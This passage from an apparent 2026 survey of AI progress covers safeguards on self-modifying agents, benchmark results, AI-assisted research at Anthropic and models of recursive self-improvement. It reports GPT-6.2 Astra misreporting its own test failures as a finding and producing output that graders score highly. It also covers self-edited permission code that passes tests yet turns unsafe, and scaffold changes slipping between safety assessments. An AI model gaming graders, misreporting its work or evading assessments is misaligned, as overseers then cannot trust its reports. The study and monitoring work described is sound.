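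Wang and colleagues propose two gates to prevent this. An edit must keep the agent within a set of models whose capacity is limited in advance, and it must lower the error on separate validation data by at least 2ε plus a margin τ, where ε is the largest likely difference between measured and true error for any model in the set. If ε is one percentage point and τ is half a point, the measured error has to fall by at least 2.5 points. Even if the old model's true error was one point lower than measured and the new model's is one point higher, the true error has still fallen by at least half a point. The same validation data can be used for any number of edits because ε covers every model in the set. In a simulation, an agent with both gates accepted a few early edits and then stopped, while agents without them kept making changes and got worse on new data.

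The theorem is less useful for large networks than this suggests. A network of fixed size always has limited capacity, but the random-label experiments showed that the limit is so high that ε is useless. An agent that exceeds the limit won't necessarily fail, because it can learn from one particular source of data without a guarantee that covers every possible source. Like earlier guarantees, the theorem assumes independent data from a source that the agent does not affect.

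A second result concerns how far improvement can go. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, consider an agent that revises its work in rounds, with each round raising its quality. If the set of changes within its reach is fixed, quality has a ceiling B, and all the gains together can't exceed the distance to it:

η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ B − V₀

where V₀ is the quality at the start and η the gain in each round. If an agent starts at 40% and its ceiling is 90%, at most ten rounds can bring five points or more, and the gains must eventually shrink toward zero. Gains that always stay above some fixed amount are possible only if the reachable set keeps growing. Growth is no guarantee of this, because the set may grow while the gains still shrink.

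The mathematics here is elementary, as Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues say. It is harder to determine which kind of set a real system has. They suggest that an agent with frozen weights can enlarge its reachable set by rewriting its scaffold, for instance by writing a tool to check solutions it could not check before. The frozen model would still limit the agent eventually, but progress towards that limit could be uneven, and nobody knows how high it is. They propose an experiment to test this but have not run it. In their data, repeated revision levels off, both on SWE-bench tasks and in 401 real programming sessions. Programmers' work levelled off in the same way before AI tools, so the pattern is not enough to identify the cause.

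In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a successor to the DGM in which an agent compares its records on several tasks, or its own record with another agent's on the same task, before it edits itself. Changes to the scaffold alone raised a frozen model with 35 billion parameters from 50.8% to 93.3% on a set of programming exercises in several languages. The same scaffold brought a different model to 96.9%. The experiment does not settle whether the reachable set grew, because the original agent might have solved many of the same exercises given enough attempts. But a forecast based on the frozen model's score with its first scaffold would have been more than 40 points too low. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues point out that current safety frameworks schedule new assessments around training, so changes to a scaffold between assessments may go unnoticed.

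### How unsafe code stays in use

In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models repeatedly edit small programs that must check permissions before they act. In one case, the original program checks permission before every action. A faster version remembers the answer and checks again only when the version number of the user's access token changes, and it passes every test. Later the service begins to allow delegated permission, which someone else can withdraw without changing that number. If that happens, the faster program continues to act without permission, while the original is still correct.

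The researchers introduced rule changes of this kind after four generations of editing. Twenty-two of 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had optimised became unsafe, although all had passed the full set of earlier tests. They then continued 72 runs, with three different models as editors, and varied which programs had to pass tests that reflected the new rules.

| Programs tested under the new rules | Runs ending with an unsafe program in use | Unsafe on separately written tests |
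|---|---|---|
| None | 22 of 72 | 23 of 72 |
| Only the program chosen for editing | 22 of 72 | 23 of 72 |
| Only the program put into use | 0 of 72 | 2 of 72 |
| Both | 0 of 72 | 0 of 72 |

The unsafe programs stayed in use because the system ranked them by scores from before the change. A further experiment with 48 runs used the DGM's own functions for choosing parents and managing the archive. In 22 of them, old scores kept unsafe programs in use through the hundredth edit, even though every affected archive also contained a correct program. Updating the scores solved the problem on the original tests before the editor had written any new code. On separately written tests, 3 of the 48 runs were still unsafe, because the updated scores could not reflect faults that the original tests missed.

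Failures also persisted because many systems keep the current program when no proposed replacement passes, even if the current program has failed too. In each of 14 cases where the current program and both proposals failed, keeping the current program left the system unsafe, and restoring the original made it safe. If no stored program is correct under the new rules, the system has to pause until one is.

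In the main experiment, fully testing each program or returning to an earlier version that passed current tests produced fully correct programs that still used over 43% fewer resources to run than the originals, not counting the resources used for testing. But the tasks were small, with exact rules about what was allowed, and each run began with a program known to be correct, advantages that a developer of a general assistant doesn't have.

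### Rules for locked and adaptive systems

Medical device regulators were early to face the problem of software that changes. In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) distinguished "locked" algorithms, which do not change with use and always give the same result for the same input, from adaptive ones. Manufacturers can update locked software, but a significant change normally requires a new application. Under a law passed in December 2022, a manufacturer can instead ask the FDA to approve future changes in advance, in a predetermined change control plan.

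In its guidance, the FDA asks that such a plan describe the intended changes, set out a protocol for developing and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. For example, a maker of software that finds tumours in scans might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners and set a minimum accuracy that each new version must reach on fresh test images. The maker can then release those versions without a new application. Using the software for a different disease would fall outside the plan. The guidance covers both automatic changes and changes that people make.

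The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or as safety components of products. Such a system must pass a conformity assessment before it goes on sale, and again after any substantial modification. For systems that go on learning, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented for the first assessment do not count as substantial. The Act also requires developers to reduce the risk that a learning system's biased outputs will become its later inputs. Most of the high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to postpone them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

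Both sets of rules work only if someone can describe the changes beforehand. This is possible for a tumour detector that learns from more scans, and perhaps for an agent that is allowed to edit only one named part of its scaffold. The developers of a hyperagent could specify the tests that each new version must pass, but they could not list the changes in advance.

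## What deep learning can and cannot do in late 2026

The American and European rules both rely on testing each new version, and the leading models in late 2026 perform very unevenly on tests. Systems that have settled famous problems in mathematics still sometimes miscount the coffee mugs in a photograph.

### Proofs and long projects

In November 2026, Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about where a certain function equals zero. The result limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. It means the standard estimate of the number of primes below x is off by at most about √x × ln(x)/25. For x = 1 trillion, that is about 1.1 million out of 37.6 billion primes. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude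 to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. This was safe because the checker rejects any cut that breaks the argument.

In October, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof, also checked in Lean, that refutes the exponential time hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of setting n variables to true or false so that every condition on a list holds, where each condition involves three variables. Trying every setting takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. Most researchers believed that the steps needed by any method would grow exponentially with n, but OpenAI's model found a method whose steps grow more slowly. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

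Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems, show how quickly this ability grew. The best score was about 5% in July 2025. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro later reached 38%. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has access to 28 of the original 48 problems, but GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the 20 it could not have seen (55%) than on the other 28 (25%). In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, and QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reported that AI had solved every problem at least once.

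Agents also complete many software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, in line with the growth in METR's time horizons. *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* (Hindustan Times) describes an experiment in which an engineer asked Claude Fable 5.2 for a prototype operating system. The model started from an empty folder, coordinated more than 1,000 copies of itself for eight days, and produced a system that starts up on a laptop, with its own drivers, windows and installer. Linford (2026) reports in *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* that the same model wrote a machine-checkable proof of Fermat's last theorem in 30 hours.

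Announcements like these show what is possible but not how often an attempt succeeds. When OpenAI published solutions to ten open problems in August 2026, Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, one of its researchers said the company had also tried other major problems without success. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, measured a success rate by fixing a list of 68 open problems in advance and giving five AI systems $300 of computation for each. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the other four systems solved none. Solving 3% is still remarkable, given the small budget and that the problems had resisted mathematicians, but someone who had read only the announcements would probably have guessed a much higher figure.

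### Easy questions, asked more than once

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question shows a group of mugs and asks how many of those in front are not steaming. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in groups of four close variants, each built from a question that at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 got wrong at least once in four tries.

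The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required a model to be right across repeated tries and variants, their average fell to 85.8%. Each model got at least one right answer in every group of tries and variants, so the models mostly failed at things they could sometimes do.

Part of this fall is arithmetic. If a model is right 97% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it gets four answers in a row right 89% of the time, and twenty in a row 54% of the time. A model that always fails on the same 3% of questions and never on the rest stays at 97% however many times each question is repeated. Both models have the same average accuracy, but repeating a question exposes only the first model's mistakes, so a user would want to treat them differently.

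Consistency also matters in professional work. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of questions about real spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five attempts. If all the questions were equally hard and the mistakes independent, it would answer about 91% correctly on a single attempt.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam*, and extra reasoning helped much less with vision than with text. That share depends on the mix of questions, and because Kelly and colleagues built the test from known failures, error rates on ordinary easy questions are probably lower. Other tests also found weaknesses in vision. In *StateSight* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning from images, models' most common kind of error was misperceiving or misreconstructing the picture, ahead of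 faulty reasoning about it. *HumanSightBench* (2026) found consistent weaknesses using 2,876 image questions that people answer reliably.

### Paid work

The Remote Labor Index, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In Anthropic's results from November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, a sixteenfold improvement in thirteen months, but still fell short on most projects. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored about 21%.

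Epoch AI tested models on its own work, such as planning research and designing graphics, and judged them by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in the first round the leading models met 65% of the requirements on average, and did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on answer length that 22% of runs returned nothing, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

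A model that scores 65% may have done less than 65% of the work, because the requirements it misses may be the hard ones and a person still has to find the mistakes. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models in the second round met the employee standard. However, Fable 5.2 averaged about 82%, and Epoch had already removed the task of making basic charts because a model could usually do it acceptably in one try.

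### Guessing

Language models sometimes state falsehoods instead of declining to answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often this happens among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. The last column of this table assumes, for illustration, that each model answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly.

| Model | Guesses when it does not know | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
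|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% | 24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% | 20 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% | 4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 2 |

Some guessing by base models is unavoidable. Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI argued in 2025 that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear there only once, a base model will get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong, because it can't work them out from the rest of the data. But a fine-tuned model can decline to answer. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing always scores better on average than declining. If a wrong answer loses three points, guessing scores better only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right. The wide range in the table suggests that high rates of guessing come more from developers' choices than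 from deep learning itself.

### What a network can represent and what training can find

In 1989 George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik and colleagues, proved that a network with one hidden layer and enough units can approximate any continuous function over a limited range of inputs as closely as one likes. This result is called universal approximation. If the units replace negative sums with zero, each can add one bend to a line, so a network with a single input can follow any curve with short straight pieces. Ten equal pieces reproduce x² between 0 and 1 to within 0.0025, and twenty reduce the largest error to a quarter of that.

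The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. The network may need an enormous number of units, since dividing each of ten inputs into ten intervals already gives ten billion cells. For some functions, adding layers can reduce that number. The theorem also applies only within the chosen range. Outside it, the ten-piece network continues in a straight line, and for x = 2 it outputs 2.9 instead of 4.

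The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will find the right weights. Suppose each input is a row of 50 zeros and ones, and the answer depends on whether the number of ones in 25 secret positions is even or odd. A small network can represent this rule. But a network that has found 24 of the 25 positions does no better than guessing, because the missing position changes the answer for half of all inputs. The slopes of the loss therefore contain almost no information about which positions matter. Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed in 2017 that gradient descent fails on problems of this kind. Ordinary algebra can find the secret positions from fewer than a hundred examples, so the data contain enough information, but gradient descent can't use it. A language model that can write and run a program can also solve the problem, provided it recognises it.

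### Fixed depth and step-by-step reasoning

Nearly all large language models are transformers. In each layer of a transformer, an operation called attention lets every position in the text draw on information from other positions. The number of layers is fixed, so a single pass through the network takes the same number of successive steps for a hard question as for an easy one.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that this limits what a transformer can compute in one pass. If its arithmetic has limited precision, a circuit whose number of layers doesn't grow with the length of the input can do the same calculation. Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and the input is a list of swaps. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory is true, no such circuit can find the ball for lists of every length, so neither can a transformer in one pass. In practice the limit isn't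 very restrictive for this problem, because a network could combine swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, getting through 1,024 swaps in ten rounds. Other problems, such as working out what an arbitrary program will have done after a million steps, have no known shortcut like this.

Step-by-step reasoning lifts the limit. If the model writes down where the ball is after each swap, it can find the next position from the last one and a single swap, which takes very few layers. The text it has written serves as memory, and each new token adds another pass through the network. In a later paper, Merrill and Sabharwal proved that transformers allowed a polynomial number of reasoning steps in the length of the input can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time. Like universal approximation, this result concerns what some setting of the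 weights can do. A trained model also makes mistakes, which add up over a long chain of steps unless it checks its work.

Some supposed limits have lost their support. In 2023 Josh Alman and Zhao Song showed that, if a strong version of the exponential time hypothesis is true, no method can in general calculate attention much faster than by comparing every pair of tokens. Both that version and the hypothesis itself were disproved in October 2026, so their proof no longer rules out a faster method, though there may still be none.

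Training methods impose a further limit. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the result, and no program can check exactly what a user wanted. Mowshowitz complains in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user was asking for, and that it is very good at producing what an automatic grader will score highly. This is one reviewer's impression, though it fits Epoch's finding that models do worse on open-ended work. Models can also be trained on people's judgements, but these are slower to collect and easier to satisfy with work that only looks good.

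### Whether deep learning is enough

Several prominent researchers have argued that deep learning alone will not lead to general intelligence. François Chollet argued in 2019 that a system can become skilled at almost any task with enough training data, so a test of intelligence should measure how efficiently it learns something new. He designed the ARC puzzles to measure this. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, puts an agent into unfamiliar interactive environments and compares the number of actions it takes with the number people need.

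OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation called effectively human parity on the benchmark. That score depended on OpenAI's own scaffold. Buntz (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* that the model scored 62.7% with the standard scaffold, still about twice the 30.2% that OpenAI lists for Claude Opus 5. These results make it hard to argue that such systems can only repeat what was in their training data, though the foundation has cautioned that a near-perfect score does not prove general intelligence.

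Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has argued against language models in particular that if each token has a probability e of taking an answer off course, the chance that an answer of n tokens stays right is (1 − e)ⁿ. With e = 1% and n = 1,000, this is about 0.004%. But the formula holds only if the model never corrects a mistake. If it corrects 99.9% of them, the chance rises to 99%. Without such corrections, eight days of work on an operating system would have almost no chance of success.

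LeCun also argues that text is a poor basis for understanding the physical world, and that machines need to learn a model of it from video and other sensory data. The errors in *Humanity's First Exam* give this argument some support. But Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test of controlling a simulated two-armed robot, and outperformed most systems built specially for robots. Mowshowitz writes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Anthropic reports improvement even on robotics tasks the model was not explicitly trained for.

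The psychologist Gary Marcus has long held that neural networks need to be combined with explicit symbols and rules. In 2025 he argued that the best systems were already doing this by writing and running code. Much of the evidence from 2026 fits that description. Lean and the Python interpreter are fixed programs with rules written by people, and the most reliable results come from fields where such programs can check the answers. But in these systems the network finds the proof, writes the code and decides when to use a tool. The evidence therefore supports Marcus's view as a claim about reliability, but counts against the claim that networks can't learn to reason. Whether to call the combination "deep learning alone" is largely a matter of definition.

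People's reasoning may also be less rule-based than this debate assumes. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that people and language models share mechanisms in everyday reasoning. When people answered a question wrongly and then saw it again, their responses were moderately consistent, so not all of their mistakes were momentary slips.

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued in 2025 that language models learn mainly by imitating people and do not go on learning from the consequences of their own actions. The new benchmark results do not resolve this objection. Models now do some of this learning during training, through reinforcement learning, but learning after release is still difficult because changing a network's weights while it is in use can damage what it has already learned.

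### Which task will fail

Average scores can be very stable while results on individual tasks change. In tests for Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 problems in each of two runs, which used different software around the model. It solved eight different problems in total, so it solved only four in both runs. Someone who used the first run to predict the second would have got the score exactly right but two of the six solved problems wrong.

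An overall score can also hide a model's weakness in one field. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra had the highest score on Epoch's general index, at 166 to Claude Fable 5.1's 164, but scored 164 to Fable's 167 on software engineering. Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, roughly tied with Fable 5.2 on the general index but scored 17 points lower on Epoch's own work. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first across 206 professional tasks but found it bad at software engineering.

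A task's difficulty for people is a poor guide to where a model will fail. A person who can prove a theorem in number theory can surely count mugs, because people learn to count long before they learn number theory. Models acquire their abilities in a different order and from different data, so a model that can prove the theorem may still miscount the mugs.

More specific information improves forecasts. In *Humanity's First Exam*, a forecaster who knows that a question depends on looking closely at a picture can predict results better than one who knows only the average. But someone who wants a model to read the gauges in a particular factory still has to test it on those gauges, several times each and under the factory's lighting.

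## 2026: AI systems that help build their successors

AI companies use their models every day to help develop the next ones. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

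Anthropic acknowledges that the factor of eight almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the amount of code, not its value. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that if the new lines are as good as the old ones, coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's total output. Others at METR disagree with some of the assumptions and with the conclusion.

### What AI does and what people still do

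Claude is best at experiments whose goal someone else has set. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small network and asks the model to speed it up without failing any checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup.

The size of such gains depends on how much the starting code can still be improved. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a similar task with much less left to improve, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had already cut the time from 45 minutes to under two. METR let six models work on it alone, with up to $10,000 for each run, and the best two gained about 1% and 1.5%. Human contributors had spent roughly $2,500 for each percent, by METR's very uncertain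 estimate, so $10,000 would have paid for about 4%. Newer models may do better.

Choosing what to investigate is harder to automate. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, rated the model's suggestion above the researcher's choice 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step had been a good one, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time.

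In another experiment, Claude agents worked on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant doing no better than the weak supervisor alone, and 100% meant matching a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents designed all their own experiments and reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computation. People chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

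In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader estimate in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement (level 0) to full autonomy (level 5). Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that at level 4, where AI "leads", a model can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude had reached this level for 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. For more than 90% of the work, it did large parts under close direction or worked more independently. It did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

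These percentages are partly Claude's assessment of itself. According to IT Home's *Claude Already Leads 26% of Internal AI R&D Work* (2026), Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its July records and sorted them into 542 categories. Claude then studied how people and models had done the tasks, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the levels. The rise since February is probably too large to be an error of judgement, but the exact 26% figure is less reliable.

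People see only a small part of this work directly. Raj reports that about 30,000 agents were active at any time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked every action and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 of those reached a person.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

None of these figures measures how much faster the models themselves are improving, and employees' impressions are a poor substitute. In METR's May 2026 survey of AI users, the median respondent reported that AI made them three times as fast but increased the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. The same month, METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that a survey of the company's staff gave little evidence about the risk from automated research, and that the report did not adequately support its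 conclusion.

Anthropic then gave METR much better evidence. From 12 August to 29 October, METR's researchers studied benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training computation and algorithmic efficiency, and internal surveys. They also interviewed about 15 members of staff. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

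The main measure was Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's general index, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the central finding that the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The company had therefore made about two years of progress, at the old rate, in one year. METR's overall judgement was less precise than this interval, and its researchers would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

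METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the change. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), it tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI. If we simply take 80% of the 0.9 increase, AI accounts for 0.72, and without it Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. Other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

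AI sped up research mainly by assisting people. In a reply included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR's view was that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. But METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more.

The public can check little of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, which McCandlish said was commercially sensitive and could help competitors to go faster. The 1.9 figure remains, but the reasons for the 80% estimate are missing. METR also gave two reasons it might have overestimated the acceleration. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, and models may improve faster on these than on other work. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow. However, KSL's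 *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR judged Anthropic's public risk report from August to have understated the acceleration.

### When a feedback loop runs away

A doubled pace could be a one-time increase or the start of a process in which each gain speeds up the next. Good assumed such a process in his argument for an intelligence explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows which quantity has to be measured to tell these cases apart.

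Let A be algorithmic efficiency, defined so that doubling A halves the computation needed to train a model of a given ability. In the simplest form of their model, A grows at the rate

dA/dt = k × A^E

where k is a constant. The return parameter E is the percentage by which the pace of discovery rises when A rises by 1%, with the number of researchers and chips held fixed. Doubling A multiplies the pace by 2^E. But the next doubling also requires twice as much improvement, so it takes 2^(1−E) times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes a year, the later ones take:

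| E | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 13.8 months | 20.9 months | 41.8 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.2 | 10.4 months | 6.9 months | 3.4 months |

When E is 0.8, the loop helps, but less and less over time. When E is 1.2, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into less than eight years. No real process can do that, so E would eventually have to fall. Cunningham and colleagues call the case above 1 "self-sustaining acceleration" and stress that it may be temporary.

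E combines two effects:

E = a + b × c

Here a measures how earlier discoveries affect the search for new ones, c is the percentage gain in a model's ability from 1% more efficiency, and b is the percentage gain in the pace of discovery from 1% more ability. Suppose a is 0.4, b is 0.8 and c is 0.5. Then E is 0.8. If models become twice as useful to researchers, so that b is 1.6, E rises to 1.2 and progress keeps accelerating. Studies of software and AI research have put a below 1, so E can exceed 1 only if AI contributes enough to make up the difference. In a METR note from July 2026, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham call the effect of ability on discovery the most uncertain part of the model.

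Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that acceleration sustains itself if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports from engineers suggest the gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, a 15% gain per point would make research about four times as productive, compared with 2.4 times for 9%. The loop therefore seems to have been below the threshold, though there is ample evidence that the gain per point has been rising. Whitfill and Cunningham describe the calibration as very loose, and it came before METR's assessment.

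METR's finding does not prove that E has passed 1. If AI doubled researchers' output in 2026 but never helped more than that, progress would speed up, but the feedback would not keep increasing the pace. To distinguish this from continuing acceleration, researchers would have to measure whether further gains in AI's ability raise the pace again, and by how much.

### The case for bottlenecks

E can fall because some necessary part of the work has not sped up. If two computations each use half of the compute for training, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, the total falls only to 55%. Removing that computation entirely would at most double the overall efficiency. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic already encountered it when Claude began writing so much code that reviewing it by hand became a bottleneck.

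Computation may be the next bottleneck, because researchers need it to test their ideas. According to one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used 10% of its research computation in 2024 for final training runs and 90% for experiments. If AI produces ten times as many ideas but the company has the same chips, most of the ideas will have to wait to be tested. Better researchers might need fewer experiments because they choose them well. An attempt to measure how far labour can replace experimental computation was inconclusive. Past algorithmic progress also coincided with growth in computation, and shortages of power or capital could slow that growth.

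In *The sample efficiency black hole*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that data matter more than ideas about training. He estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens before adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, at least 50,000 times as many. Models also need examples and marking schemes from hundreds of experts for each professional skill. He points out that openly available models lag the best closed ones by only about four months. Competitors can copy data by questioning a model through its public interface but can't copy training tricks that way, so he concludes that data must be driving most of the progress.

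If this is right, an AI system that is excellent at designing training methods would still have to wait for experts in other fields. The argument is less convincing for AI research, because much of that work can be checked automatically, and models can generate their own practice material where such checks exist. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a study arguing that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data. Models could therefore improve rapidly at algorithms, code and mathematics but much more slowly at work that is hard to check.

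METR found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, training computation, experiments or data that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. Its researchers were not confident in this finding because their view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as they received more detailed information. Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis.

### How far to extrapolate

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks the acceleration could go very far. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she argues in three steps that AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two.

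A model's ability depends on the computation used to train it and on the efficiency of its algorithms. Suppose that algorithms used to supply 60% of the growth in ability and computation 40%. To double that growth without faster growth in computation, algorithms would have to supply 160% of the original total, about 2.7 times as much as before. Cotra's range for this multiple is about 2 to 3.

Discovering better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace of discovery grows with the square root of each. Making discovery 2.7 times as fast with the same chips then requires about seven times as much labour.

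Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to help more and more just to maintain the new pace. Cotra's final estimate is that researchers now get about ten times as much done. If this factor keeps growing as models improve, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

Cotra describes the factor of ten as very uncertain, and each step depends on an assumption that nobody has measured well. For example, if labour counts for two thirds of discovery instead of half, the factor of seven in the second step falls to about 4.4. She finds some support in informal polls of Anthropic's staff, who said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and individual gains do not add up to the same gain for the company. The two numbers may agree by coincidence.

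Mowshowitz accepts a similar timetable. He also cites an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and comes close to automating it fully by the end of that year. That forecast assumes that the remaining tasks can be automated as readily as the earlier ones. There is less evidence of progress on some of them, such as choosing problems and deciding which results to trust.

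Whitfill and Cunningham are more cautious. They list several ways an acceleration might fizzle out, but find no overwhelming evidence for any of them, and conclude that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The companies expect AI to do more of the research but describe the end point differently. Anthropic sets out three possible futures. In the first, which it considers unlikely, the trend stalls. In the second, AI does most of the work while people set the direction, and Anthropic thinks its evidence points to this future. In the third, AI systems design their successors by themselves, and Anthropic warns that the rare misbehaviour of present models could then compound from one generation to the next. OpenAI says it is making strong progress toward an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

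The dispute over "recursive self-improvement" is partly about what the term means. Whitfill and Cunningham found that some people use it for any feedback from a model's abilities to later models, while others require growth faster than exponential. Anthropic requires that AI develop its successor without people. The process is well under way by the loosest definition but has not begun by Anthropic's, so someone who denies that it is happening may still accept all of METR's measurements.

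### Trends from the years of human research

Forecasters have mostly fitted their trends to years when people did nearly all the research. Extending Anthropic's earlier trend by one year from October 2025 would have predicted only about half of the progress that followed. People who tried to allow for AI's contribution also guessed too low. Mowshowitz recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

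Outsiders may also notice such a change late. The scores of Anthropic's released models alone were consistent with a single jump followed by growth at the old rate. The continued acceleration became clear only when METR included the company's unreleased models.

AI progress can accelerate for reasons other than AI's help with research. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, a new method introduced by people.

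### Computation and loss as guides

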